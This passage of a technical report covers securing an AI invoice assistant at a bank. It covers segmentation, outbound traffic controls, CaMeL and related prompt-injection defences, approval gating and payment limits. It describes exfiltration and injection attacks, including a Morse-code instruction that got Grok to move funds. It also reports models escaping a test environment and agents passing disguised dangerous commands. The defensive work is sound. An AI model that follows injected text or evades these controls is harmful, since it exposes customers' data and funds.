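The set of permissions never shrinks, even if each token lasts only 15 minutes. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) presents this as useful for long tasks that need more privileges as they go on, and it does prevent a client from losing permissions it still needs. For the example assistant, the simple remedy is to start a new session for every invoice and have the authorisation server refuse any permission beyond the fixed list. Asking the clerk to approve each addition is a weaker check. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding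 agent approved 93% of permission requests.

An assistant can also do harm using only the access it was given. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) defines a confused deputy as a model that uses a legitimate capability for an unintended person or purpose. A policy engine can check the person, because the token names them, but it usually can't check the purpose. If a fraudster gets the bank to record a fake invoice from a real supplier, the assistant may draft the payment without breaking any access rule. If the assistant is allowed to email suppliers, it could also send one supplier's details to another. Permissions tight enough to prevent this would also stop the assistant from doing its job, so the bank needs separate limits on payments and on the content of messages.

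Rights can also combine across agents, as they would if a separate ledger agent gave the assistant a path back to the ledger. Let A₁ be the supplier assistant's rights and A₂ those of a customer-service agent that can read the customer database. If the second agent answers the first one's questions, the pair can do anything in A₁ ∪ A₂. To prevent this, the second agent has to pass the supplier assistant's identity to the database with each request, and the database should allow only actions in A₁ ∩ A₂. That set doesn't include reading customer records, so the database rejects the request. Microsoft also advises every downstream system to check rights again instead of trusting the agent that called it.

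Checking each call this way doesn't account for what an agent has already read. An agent could read private data, give up its access, and then gain permission to send email while the data is still in its input. Parkinson and colleagues propose that a session keep a record of every risky property it has had, and that any agents it starts inherit the record. The software would refuse a request that completed a forbidden combination, such as the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. As a session came closer to that point, new permissions would use up more of a limited budget. If φ is the share of the forbidden properties the session would have, the cost is multiplied by

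s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Having one of the three properties gives a multiplier of 1.5, and having two gives 3. The proposal has not yet been tested in practice, and its authors acknowledge that the record can't track data that an agent passes to an unrelated agent, for instance through a shared folder.

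## Separate networks and restrict outgoing traffic

After the access cuts, the example assistant can still send email and make web requests. The bank can block both on its network. Network restrictions also make stolen credentials less useful, because a thief can't use a ledger password from a computer that can't connect to the ledger.

### How segmentation differs from permissions

Segmentation determines which machines can contact a system, usually through firewalls that check each connection against a list of rules. Permissions control what an account may do on the system once connected.

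An intruder with a stolen credential needs both. Let C be the set of pairs (u, v) in which u holds a credential that system v accepts, and N the set of pairs in which the network carries traffic from u to v. On the map of a breach, the intruder can use only the arrows in

C ∩ N

Suppose six machines, including a backup server and a test machine, hold a copy of the ledger password. If all six can connect to the ledger, an attacker who controls any of them can log in. If the firewall lets only one of them connect, the attacker can use the password only from that machine. The attacker may then try to break into it from another machine, which security teams call lateral movement, so the bank has to restrict connections to it as well.

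Segmentation also helps against software flaws that let an attacker in without a password, because the attacker still has to reach the flawed software over the network. It does much less for cloud services that anyone on the internet can contact. Firewalls inside customers' own networks could not have stopped the Drift thefts because the stolen data was stored at Salesforce. Some cloud services let a customer accept logins only from approved IP addresses, which partly restores the protection.

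Micro-segmentation applies the same idea to much smaller groups, sometimes a single program. If 40 servers in a zone can all contact each other, there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 possible connections, counting each direction separately. If the bank splits the servers into eight groups of five and permits only 20 connections between groups, 8 × 5 × 4 + 20 = 180 remain.

According to *The Journey to Zero Trust* (2025), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), organisations can enforce micro-segmentation in many places, including an application, a database or a dedicated device. The rules can depend on a connection's context as well as its network address, and can apply after the connection has started. For example, a rule could let the assistant's program contact the ledger but block every other program on the same server from doing so.

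The drawback of segmentation is that it requires many rules. *PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation Guidance for Modern Network Architectures* (2024) warns that cloud systems change so much that segmentation is hard to maintain. For example, a rule based on a server's address can become wrong when the cloud provider gives that address to another machine.

### Zones for an AI deployment

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Baseline security requirements for network security zones* defines a zone as a networking environment with a well-defined perimeter and connection points. An AI deployment like the example assistant could use seven zones.

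| Zone | What it contains | Connections it may open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside content | Mail software and a web search program | To the internet; to the tool gateway, to deliver invoices |
| Model service | The model, or a relay to the company that runs it | None, except from the relay to that company |
| Tool gateway | The host, the policy engine and stored credentials | To the model service, with the model's input; to internal data, with approved queries; to payment systems, with new drafts |
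| Internal data | Supplier file, ledger, customer database, document store | None |
| Payment systems | The payment queue and the software that releases payments | To internal data, to look up accounts and record payments; to payment networks, with released payments |
| Logs | Records of requests, decisions and network traffic | None |
| Testing | Trial versions of the assistant, with invented data | None outside the zone |

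Staff computers may connect to the tool gateway, and every zone except testing may add records to the logs. Firewalls block everything else. Administrators need their own network for maintaining these machines, so that someone who breaks into an ordinary staff computer cannot change the firewall rules.

A firewall rule specifies which side may open a connection, but data can then flow both ways. In this layout, the mail software opens the connection, delivers each invoice to the gateway, and gets back only a fixed confirmation. If the gateway instead requested invoices from the mail software, a misled model could hide stolen text in the request and so pass it to software with internet access.

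The model service has no network path to the ledger. The gateway fetches the ledger data the model uses and adds it to the model's input. An attacker who broke into the model service could read the text passing through it and alter the model's requests, but could not query the ledger directly or bypass the policy engine.

Other zones can add log entries but cannot change or delete them. This makes it harder for an intruder to hide a theft, as the intruder at Cloudflare tried to do. Log entries can also contain text from a malicious invoice, so the program that displays them should not load links or images.

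For cloud systems, GovTech Singapore's *Network Security* similarly recommends putting internet-facing services in public segments and sensitive systems in private segments with limited outgoing access.

### How to control outgoing traffic

The network should refuse all outgoing connections by default and permit only the few that the work requires. Blocking known bad addresses is much weaker, because an attacker can register a new one within minutes. Each permitted destination needs an exact name, a purpose and an owner. Approving every address that ends in a large cloud provider's name would also allow connections to many of that provider's other customers.

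The firewall should let programs contact the outside only through a proxy, which is a server that makes requests on their behalf. When the web search program asks for a page, the proxy can work through these checks:

1. It checks which program is asking and whether that program may use the site.
2. It looks up the site's network address itself. If the program could do this, it could leak data without opening a page, by asking for the address of a made-up site name that contains stolen text. Whoever runs the attacker's domain would see the name.
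3. It decrypts the request and checks the full page address, the size, any attached files and the account in use.
4. If the site redirects the request to another site, the proxy starts again from the first check.
5. It records the request and its decision.

Decrypting traffic makes the proxy a sensitive system, because anyone who breaks into it can read everything that passes through. Some programs stop working when a proxy decrypts their traffic. A bank may then have to either approve the destination without seeing the content or stop using the program.

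These rules must also cover the screen where the clerk reads the assistant's answers, since the EchoLeak and Ramp attacks both sent data out through an image that loaded automatically. The simplest fix is to show answers as plain text, with no images, active links or formulas. Chat and email programs may also fetch a linked page to show a preview, so the bank should switch previews off for the assistant's output.

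Blocking outgoing traffic by default works whether or not the model follows a hostile instruction. A firewall that allowed only exact, approved domain names would also have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending stolen credentials to its lookalike domain. The malware would still have run and could have damaged anything else it had access to.

### Why an approved destination can still carry data out

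An approved service may forward data to an unapproved destination, as Microsoft Teams did in EchoLeak. Translation sites, link shorteners and web archives can do the same, so services that fetch pages for their users are poor candidates for the allowlist.

Many customers of an online service can also share the same address. If a bank approves a file-storage service for its documents, an attacker with an account there can receive files at the approved address. The same problem can arise with a model provider that lets customers upload files. The proxy should therefore attach the bank's credentials and reject any others, so that each request is limited to the bank's account as well as to the approved site.

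The recipient may be hostile, like the approved server in Microsoft's invoice example, or have been hacked. A proxy can catch an unusually large request or a list of account numbers, but it may miss data that an attacker has encoded or split into small pieces.

Limits on the size and frequency of outgoing requests slow a leak but don't stop it. Suppose a program can read a supplier file of 3,000 records, each 200 characters long. If each request can carry 2,000 characters of stolen text in a web address, the program can leak the file in 300 requests. Cutting the limit to 50 characters raises that to 12,000 requests, which would take 120 days at 100 requests a day, though one supplier's account number would still fit in a single request.

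Requests can leak data even when they contain no free text. If an attacker can see which of k permitted pages a program opens, each request can reveal up to log₂ k bits. With 1,024 pages that is 10 bits, so two requests can reveal a six-digit number. This leak is slow and takes some skill to set up. For most banks, the larger risks are approved services that forward data or let anyone open an account.

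### The example assistant after separation

The bank now stops the component with internal access from making web requests or sending email. Ordinary mail software, with no model in it, receives suppliers' messages and delivers them to the tool gateway. Staff search the web themselves through a separate program that cannot read the mailbox or any internal system. If one program could both search the web and read the mailbox, a hostile email might lead it to leak other suppliers' messages.

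| Measure | First design | After the access cuts | After separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal systems within reach | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Internal systems it can write to | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Direct ways out | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Here, a direct way out means a tool that lets the assistant send text to an outside address. Removing that tool does not change how many records the assistant can reach, and a hostile invoice can still influence it.

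Several indirect routes remain:

- **The clerk.** The assistant's answer could ask the clerk to forward some details to a "supplier", or to type a web address into a browser.
- **The model provider.** If another company runs the model, a breach there could expose the model's input.
- **Other programs.** An agent with web access might read a folder or database where the assistant's output ends up.
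- **Payments.** A released payment carries money and a reference to someone outside the bank. The model can't write the reference itself, but a fake invoice could still lead to a payment.
- **Maintenance traffic.** Crash reports and usage statistics can contain parts of the model's input, and many programs send them automatically.

The assistant also becomes less useful because it can no longer email a supplier about a missing order number or check online whether a company still exists. If 5% of the 200 daily invoices need a question to the supplier, staff have to send 10 emails a day, which takes half an hour at three minutes each. The bank could save some of this time with a tool that sends a fixed message to the address in the supplier file, with only the invoice number filled in. This would reopen an outgoing channel, but a much narrower one than free email, since the model couldn't choose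 the words or the recipient.

### What financial rules already require

Three existing sets of rules require or strongly encourage this kind of separation. The first is the Customer Security Controls Framework for users of Swift, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. The second is PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. The third is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which sets out the technical detail behind DORA.

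| | Swift framework | PCI DSS | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | v2026 | 4.0.1 | Consolidated text of 25 June 2024 |
| What it separates | Swift systems from the firm's general network | Card data from other systems, where a firm wants to keep those out of scope | Systems and networks, according to their importance, data and risk |
| Outgoing traffic | Controlled internet access | Only necessary traffic may leave the card-data zone | Firms must secure internet connections and prevent data leaks |
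| Regular checks | Yearly assessment | Tests of the separation | Firewall rules for critical functions every six months; network design every year |

**Swift.** The 2026 version of Swift's security controls has 26 mandatory and 6 advisory controls, according to Deloitte's *80% of major financial institutions failed their initial 2025 Swift CSP assessment*. Swift systems belong in a "secure zone" apart from the rest of the firm. The 2025 wording also requires controlled internet access for that zone and for operators' computers, as reproduced in the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026). According to Swift's *Understand Controls*, users report their compliance between July and December, and each new version is published a year before it takes effect. The 2027 version will therefore apply from next July.

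The 2026 changes extend the rules towards the systems that an AI assistant is likely to use. BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026* reports that firms must now protect new data connections between their Swift systems and the first back-office systems they link to, with older connections expected to follow in 2028. The rules now also cover programs that send payments to Swift automatically, and the assessment firm usd lists restricted internet access among the controls these programs must meet. In practice, the main protection for the back-office connections is encryption, which stops someone from altering a payment in transit but would not stop a fraudulent payment that the assistant drafted.

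Many firms find these rules hard to meet. Deloitte, which sells help with compliance, carried out more than 200 Swift assessments in 2025 and found that 80% of large financial institutions failed at first and 10% still failed after fixing problems. These figures cover all the mandatory controls, so they don't show how many firms had poor network separation. A firm that fails keeps its access to Swift, according to BDO, but other users can see its status and Swift informs the firm's supervisor.

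The networking firm NetFoundry points out that PCI DSS does not itself require segmentation. Firms segment their networks to reduce the number of systems they have to assess, and then have to test that the segmentation works. The standard does require firms to restrict traffic in and out of the card-data zone. WithPCI's *Network access to and from the cardholder data environment is restricted* says that firms must permit necessary traffic in each direction and deny the rest.

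The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is meant by "adequate network segmentation" in the PCI DSS?* treats a system as out of scope only if an attacker who controlled it could not affect the security of the card-data zone. This test is useful for any AI deployment. The example assistant handles no card data, but a network path from its gateway to a card system could still bring it into scope.

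**The EU regulation** is the broadest of the three because it applies to financial firms' systems in general. Firms must document all their network connections and data flows, use a separate network for administration, and have measures for temporarily isolating parts of the network. They must also protect logs from tampering and deletion. Firms must normally anonymise, pseudonymise or randomise real data before using it in test systems. They may use unaltered real data for specific tests, for a limited time and with approval.

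A bank could probably satisfy all three sets of rules and still let one program read both suppliers' emails and the ledger. The rules sort systems by their importance and the data they hold, but prompt injection depends on who wrote the text a system processes. BDO reports that Swift has responded to advanced AI by urging firms to apply existing controls faster and more consistently, without adding separate ones for AI. UK regulators have done much the same. Their joint statement on advanced models adds no new requirements, according to *Preparing for Mythos and Enhanced AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* by Maddox, Lee and Hirst, which recommends stronger segmentation among other measures.

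### How US banks responded to the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and gained access to systems at several organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November, Hindustan Times reported that several large and mid-sized US banks had since tightened controls on their own agents.

Four sources told the newspaper that banks were limiting what internal agents could access, for example by separating them from critical systems. Two said banks were isolating test environments from the systems that run daily operations. Banks are also putting passwords, activity records and important security controls further out of agents' reach, and are reviewing ways to disconnect an agent that malfunctions. One source concluded that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions, which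 is a good reason to enforce limits on the network.

The account relies on unnamed sources, and several details come from only one or two of them. It doesn't identify which banks made particular changes or describe their network designs, and the sources said that no bank had been affected by such an incident. cash.ch's *Insider*, which credits Reuters, adds that many banks had such restrictions before July and have tightened them since. The reports are reasonable evidence that large banks now treat their own agents as a risk to contain, but they don't show how many banks have blocked agents from connecting directly to outside networks.

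## Keep untrusted text from steering privileged actions

After separation, the example assistant has no direct way to send data outside the bank, but malicious text in an invoice can still influence the payments it drafts. The bank can remove most of this risk by having software choose which actions to take before any model reads the invoice.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. This covers the agent's answers too, since an answer can contain text that misleads another agent or a link that leaks data. A filter alone doesn't meet this standard, because the design has to work even when an injection fools the model.

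Let q be the clerk's request and x the text of the invoice. An ordinary agent chooses each action from both:

action = f(q, x)

Whoever wrote the invoice then has a say in the choice. A design that follows the principle chooses the steps from q alone, and takes from x only values that belong to a fixed set F:

steps = π(q), values = g(x) ∈ F

An attacker who controls the whole invoice can then cause at most |F| different outcomes. The bank can calculate in advance how much the worst one would cost.

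### Six design patterns and their uses in finance

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build such an agent. The financial uses below are illustrations.

In the *action-selector* pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. A bank's customer chatbot, for example, might open the latest statement, the form for blocking a card or the page for changing a password. Because the model never reads the statement, hostile text in it can't affect the model. But the chatbot can't help with requests its developers didn't foresee.

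*Plan-then-execute* lets the model see tool results only after it has committed to a list of tool calls. Asked to send today's incoming payments to the treasurer, the model plans one ledger query and one email to the treasurer's address. A malicious instruction in a payment reference can't add a second recipient, though it can change what the email says. A plan is also weak protection if its tools are broad. In the researchers' example, an assistant commits to finding and moving files, and an injection could make it move confidential ones to a public network drive.

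In the *map-reduce* pattern, a separate copy of the model, without tools, reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer. Ordinary software or another model then combines the answers. To collect this month's invoices, a bank could run one copy per file and have it return only yes or no to whether the file is one of them. Instructions hidden in a file could get that file counted as an invoice, but the sender could have done that with a fake invoice anyway. The instructions couldn't affect how the other copies treat their files.

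Simon Willison proposed the *dual LLM* pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools processes that text instead. Software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as $REPLY, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without receiving the content. A bank could answer suppliers' complaints this way, with the quarantined model drafting the reply and the privileged model sending $REPLY to the address in the supplier file. The complaint could still manipulate the draft, so the quarantined model should not receive figures that the supplier must not see.

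With *code-then-execute*, the privileged model writes a complete program, which can include loops and conditions. For a daily reconciliation, the program might match incoming payments to open invoices and list any unmatched payments for staff.

The sixth pattern, *context minimisation*, guards against hostile users. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot for a loan quote and adds an instruction to offer a lower rate. The model first turns the message into a query for the bank's current rates. The software then deletes the message, so the model writes its answer from the query and the results alone. The customer can still influence the query but can't dictate the wording of the offer.

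Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise combining patterns because no single pattern is likely to cover every threat. They support the patterns with ten worked case studies but no measurements. The best-tested design of this kind is CaMeL, a version of the code-then-execute pattern.

### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL comes from the paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It adds two things to the dual LLM pattern: a record of where each value came from, and a check before each tool call. If a clerk asked the example assistant to pay invoice 2207-118, it would work like this:

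1. The privileged model receives the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools. It sees no invoice, email or ledger entry. From the request it writes a short program in Python, a common programming language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs something from the invoice, the interpreter sends the text to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns values in a set format.
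4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin. If the program combines two values, the result carries the origins of both. Writing O(a) for the origins of a value a, the rule is O(a + b) = O(a) ∪ O(b).
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

In simplified form, the program might be:

```
invoice = get_invoice("2207-118")
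fields = reader(invoice, ["supplier", "amount", "due_date"])
if fields.supplier == "2207":
    draft_payment("2207-118", fields.amount, fields.due_date)
else:
    send_to_clerk("2207-118")
```

The invoice can affect which of the last two calls runs, but it can't add a third call. The invoice number is labeled "clerk" and the amount is labeled "invoice", so a policy could block any draft whose invoice number didn't come from the clerk.

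*CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that these policies are local in time. This makes a rule about a sequence of calls, such as "draft only one payment per invoice", harder to express than a rule about one call.

### Tasks solved, attacks stopped and running cost

CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in published tests, but it leaves many more tasks unfinished. The most relevant results are in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which reports three runs of CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 simulated banking tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports results on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with newer models. Both papers compare CaMeL with its policies on and off. With the policies off, CaMeL keeps its planning and separate reader but doesn't check the values in each call.

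| Tasks | Model | Solved, policies off | Solved, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 37.5% |
| Banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 37.5% |
| Slack | Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% (16 of 21) | 29% (6 of 21) |
| Slack | GPT-5.4 | 81% (17 of 21) | 24% (5 of 21) |

With so few tasks, these percentages are rough. The 95% interval around the 37.5% figure extends about 27 points either way.

In the banking runs that finished, no attack succeeded with the policies on, and only 5 of 622 succeeded with them off. Garby and colleagues explain that the policies added so little because, in 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needs an action that would never appear in a plan for that task. For example, an agent that has planned to summarise recent transactions has no payment step for an attacker to misuse. Planning before reading stops these attacks by itself, so the policies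 matter mainly for the other 47 pairings.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compared the whole design with unprotected agents, using five models on industrial maintenance tasks divided among several agents. CaMeL without policies cut the share of tasks solved by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. The team also ran 949 attacks per model on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, where CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that stronger attacks adapted to the model might succeed.

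Other results vary widely. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks across AgentDojo but solved only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In published figures that *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces, CaMeL solved 52.8% and 62.5% of banking tasks on two models, and one attack in 288 succeeded. Several of these comparisons come from researchers presenting a rival system, who may have put less effort into tuning CaMeL than their own. But Peters-Gill's team, which includes one of CaMeL's designers, also found a substantial loss.

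Running costs rise as well. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent for the median task. If the example assistant normally used 10,000 input tokens per invoice, processing 200 invoices a day would take 5.64 million input tokens instead of 2 million. CaMeL is also slow, which *ToolFence* (2026) attributes to the time spent writing programs, rewriting those that fail and calling the second model.

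For a bank, these results favour having the model plan its actions before it reads untrusted text, where the task allows, and writing policies for particular tool calls. A general rule against untrusted values in payments would block genuine invoices as well as false ones.

### Where the tracking can fail

CaMeL trusts the original request, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists among the gaps a business would have to close. If a clerk pastes part of a supplier's email into the request, the supplier's words reach the privileged model as though the clerk had written them. The bank can prevent this by having the clerk select an invoice from a list instead of typing a request.

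The interpreter can also fail to label secret data. Suppose a program marks every customer as rich and then removes the mark if the balance is low. CaMeL labels the mark as secret when the program changes it, but not when the program leaves it unchanged. A rich customer's mark therefore keeps its public label, and the program can email it out, revealing that the balance isn't low. Garby and colleagues found a second leak in the loop that reruns failed programs. Each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret through whether a policy blocks it, and enough reruns could reveal the whole secret. An attacker would still need a suitable program to exploit either leak, and the privileged model writes programs only from the trusted request.

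The more practical danger is a chain of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hostile instruction, which ended up in the summary. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but its program pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

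The researchers fixed this by splitting each request into an instruction, which may not contain anything derived from a tool's output, and data, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't see. No attack succeeded against this version, but its average success rate on maintenance tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's. A bank whose invoice agent passes work to a separate payment agent needs to split requests the same way, even if each agent is secure by itself.

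### One invoice through an isolated reader

The example assistant follows the same few steps for every invoice, so the bank's developers can write the program once, and no model is needed to plan the steps. The draft tool, which previously accepted only an invoice number, now also takes an amount and a due date.

1. The clerk selects invoice 2207-118, from supplier 2207.
2. The host starts a new copy of the model with no tools and gives it only the invoice. This copy is the reader.
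3. The reader returns a supplier number, an amount and a due date. Ordinary software checks that the first is four digits, the second a positive number and the third a date within the next 90 days. It rejects an answer that contains anything else.
4. The software compares the supplier number with the clerk's selection and stops if they differ.
5. It compares the amount with the maximum that the purchasing software approved for the order, here 5,000.00.
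6. It creates the draft. The payment software takes the bank account from the supplier file.
7. The host discards the reader.

Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend temporary agents, so that an injection in one task can't influence the next. In their example, a travel agent receives a flight search result containing a note that tells it to authorise a $500 payment. In their design, software converts outside content into fixed fields before the agent acts on it. If a supplier's invoice contained a similar note, the software would have no field for it.

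| What the invoice tries to do | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send the payment to a new account | Stopped | The account comes from the supplier file |
| Make the assistant look up other suppliers | Stopped | The reader has no tools |
| Release the payment immediately | Stopped | The program only creates drafts |
| Bill the bank under another supplier's number | Stopped | The number doesn't match the clerk's selection |
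| Pass hidden instructions to another model | Stopped | The answer has no room for free text |
| Claim 4,900 for goods worth 4,300 | Gets through | The amount is valid and below the approved maximum |
| Bring the due date forward | Gets through | The date is valid |

The software passes on the false amount even though it is working correctly. The invoice lists 4,900, and the reader reports 4,900. Origin tracking can show that the number came from the supplier, but it can't show whether the supplier is telling the truth, and the bank was relying on the invoice for the amount.

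Other designs have the same weakness. Garby and colleagues built an agent that stopped the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs. In those two runs, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file with a fraudulent payment request. The researchers also found this kind of failure in CaMeL's published results, and CaMeL's designers say they did not set out to stop it. To block it, an agent would have to refuse to follow payment instructions in any file, even a genuine one.

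The invoice design limits the damage. With 500,000 possible amounts from 0.01 to 5,000.00 and 90 possible dates, a hostile invoice can produce at most 45 million different drafts, each a payment of no more than 5,000 to the account on file for supplier 2207. An outsider gains nothing unless they control that account, but a dishonest supplier could gain 600 by overcharging. A delivery record would help the bank catch the overcharge, provided the bank's own staff created the record. The design also depends on the supplier file being correct, so a clerk who changes bank details because an email asks for it makes the first attack in the table possible again.

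### Separate the proposal from the execution

A bank can also check the actions an agent proposes before software carries them out. Accountants have long used separation of duties, under which nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies the idea to agents that run commands on a computer.

The system has four roles. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate, which is ordinary software with 17 rules, allows the action, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor checks the approval again and runs the action, and an auditor later reviews the log. The agent can't alter the gate, its rules or the log.

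Each approval covers the exact contents of one file and works once. Jing added both restrictions after testing. In an early version, an agent could get approval for a harmless script, replace it with a destructive one and have that run. Checking the file again just before execution raised the share of blocked attacks on the approval process from 61.3% to 90.3%. The equivalent for the example assistant would be an approval for one amount to one account that lapses if either changes.

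The test set has 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous commands, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to tamper with or reuse approvals, and 32 faults such as a missing rules file. Jing measured attack success on the 117 disguised commands that could run.

| Protection | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
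| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% |

The sandbox, an operating-system control that restricts where a program can write, stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that got past the four roles. Jing concludes that much of the security came from the sandbox rather than the governance design. A bank should likewise expect a policy engine to miss some cases, and set firm limits in the payment system itself.

The full system also blocked 6 of the 54 normal tasks, or 11.1%. All six failed because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of permitted folders, so the gate allowed work that the sandbox then blocked. Making the two lists match should prevent many of these failures.

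Written instructions were far less effective. Jing told three models to seek approval before any dangerous action and showed them 59 disguised commands. Claude Opus 5 let 53 through and GPT-6 Astra all 59. These counts treat a request for human approval as letting the command through, assuming nobody is there to refuse.

The 7.7% figure needs some caution because it comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant commands in the real sandbox, 5 of 66 had an effect, which is almost the same rate, but they were not the five the simulation had predicted. The study is a single-author preprint that used one Windows computer and no financial tasks, so it is better evidence for the order of the controls than for the rates a bank would see.

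Any bank that processes invoices in parallel can lose log records when several programs write to the log at once. With two programs writing at the same time, 9.7% of the records disappeared, and with eight, 31.3% did. Making the programs take turns prevented the loss, but each entry then took about 4.5 times as long to write.

Separation also fails if agents can approve each other's requests. An attacker who can mislead the assistant may also mislead a second agent with the same invoice, so ordinary software should control which requests go through, with human approval for the payments that need it.

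### The objection about open-ended work

These designs take away much of the adaptability that makes agents useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that their patterns deliberately prevent agents from handling arbitrary tasks. In one of their case studies, an agent that answers questions from a database can no longer use the results of one query to decide whether it needs another.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. Some tasks turned out to need a step that nobody could have predicted. In others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead, which the program then used. A finance program that asked for October's invoices could likewise pay September's unless it checked the dates. Other kinds of defence also become less useful when tasks are less predictable.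 *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five on a more dynamic set of tasks, and the best completed 53.4%, compared with about 80% on AgentDojo.

Many financial tasks, such as paying invoices, reconciling accounts and repairing payment instructions, follow fixed steps that firms wrote down long before they had agents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, and recommend building agents for particular applications instead. Even for an email and calendar assistant, they think it very unlikely that the choice and order of actions should depend on untrusted data.

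That argument is based on design, and none of these studies counts how many financial tasks it applies to. In AgentDojo's banking tests, a task such as paying a bill from a file has fixed steps but lacks a trusted source for the payee's account, which a bank with a well-kept supplier file already has. CaMeL's low score on those tests, little more than a third of tasks solved with its policies on, is therefore not clear evidence against the argument.

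Investigating a suspicious payment or a disputed contract is different, because each finding determines where to look next. A bank can let an agent investigate freely and report to a person, as long as the agent can't change records or send anything out. This restriction also satisfies Meta's Rule of Two. The same division works within invoice processing, where an invoice that doesn't fit the three fields, perhaps because it combines two currencies or deducts an earlier credit, goes to a clerk.

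## Limit payments and design approvals that work

The example assistant can only draft payments, but a false draft can look exactly like a genuine one, as with the 4,900 invoice for goods worth 4,300. Once the bank releases such a payment, it may be impossible to undo. The bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money, but the recipient may already have moved it.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a survey of security for agents that trade and make payments, that research on language models often overlooks this irreversibility. They also warn against assuming that a transaction is correct because it has settled. Payments need limits that still hold when every earlier check has let a bad instruction through.

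### What agents that hold funds have lost

The survey draws on 142 works and describes 12 ways an attack can spread through such a system, for example from injected text to a signed payment. Its lessons come from invented scenarios as well as real incidents, so it is not a count of losses. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that research on agent security is extensive but that relatively few incidents have been documented in operation. The clearest cases with published amounts involve cryptocurrency.

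One was a theft through Bankr, a service that transfers and trades cryptocurrency on plain-language instructions. Bankr creates a wallet for every account on the social network X that interacts with it, including that of xAI's chatbot Grok. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the attacker sent Grok's wallet a digital membership token that gave the wallet wider rights, then got Grok to decode a transfer instruction written in Morse code. Grok passed the instruction to Bankr's bot, which sent the attacker about $150,000 in tokens. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, a report in Russian, puts the value at about $200,000 and says that a Bankr developer reported the return of 80%. That would leave a loss of $30,000 to $40,000. Bankr had once blocked instructions from Grok's replies, but hadn't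 carried this protection over to the latest version of its agent.

A larger loss in February 2026 seems to have been a mistake. A stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320 in cryptocurrency, and the agent sent its entire holding of roughly 52 million tokens. The agent's operator valued the tokens at about $450,000, while headlines listed in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) give $250,000 and $442,000. A limit of $5,000 per payment would have cut the loss to about 1% of the operator's figure. Software can check an amount or a recipient without working out why the agent decided to pay, as *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* points out.

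The cause of a third case is unclear. On 19 May 2026 Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets, and promised to cover the losses. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that some users lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet, but nobody had confirmed the total. The founder of the security firm SlowMist thought the attacker had manipulated the agent. One victim's account of the theft suggested that the attacker had obtained the wallets' private keys some other way, in which case a limit inside the agent would not have helped.

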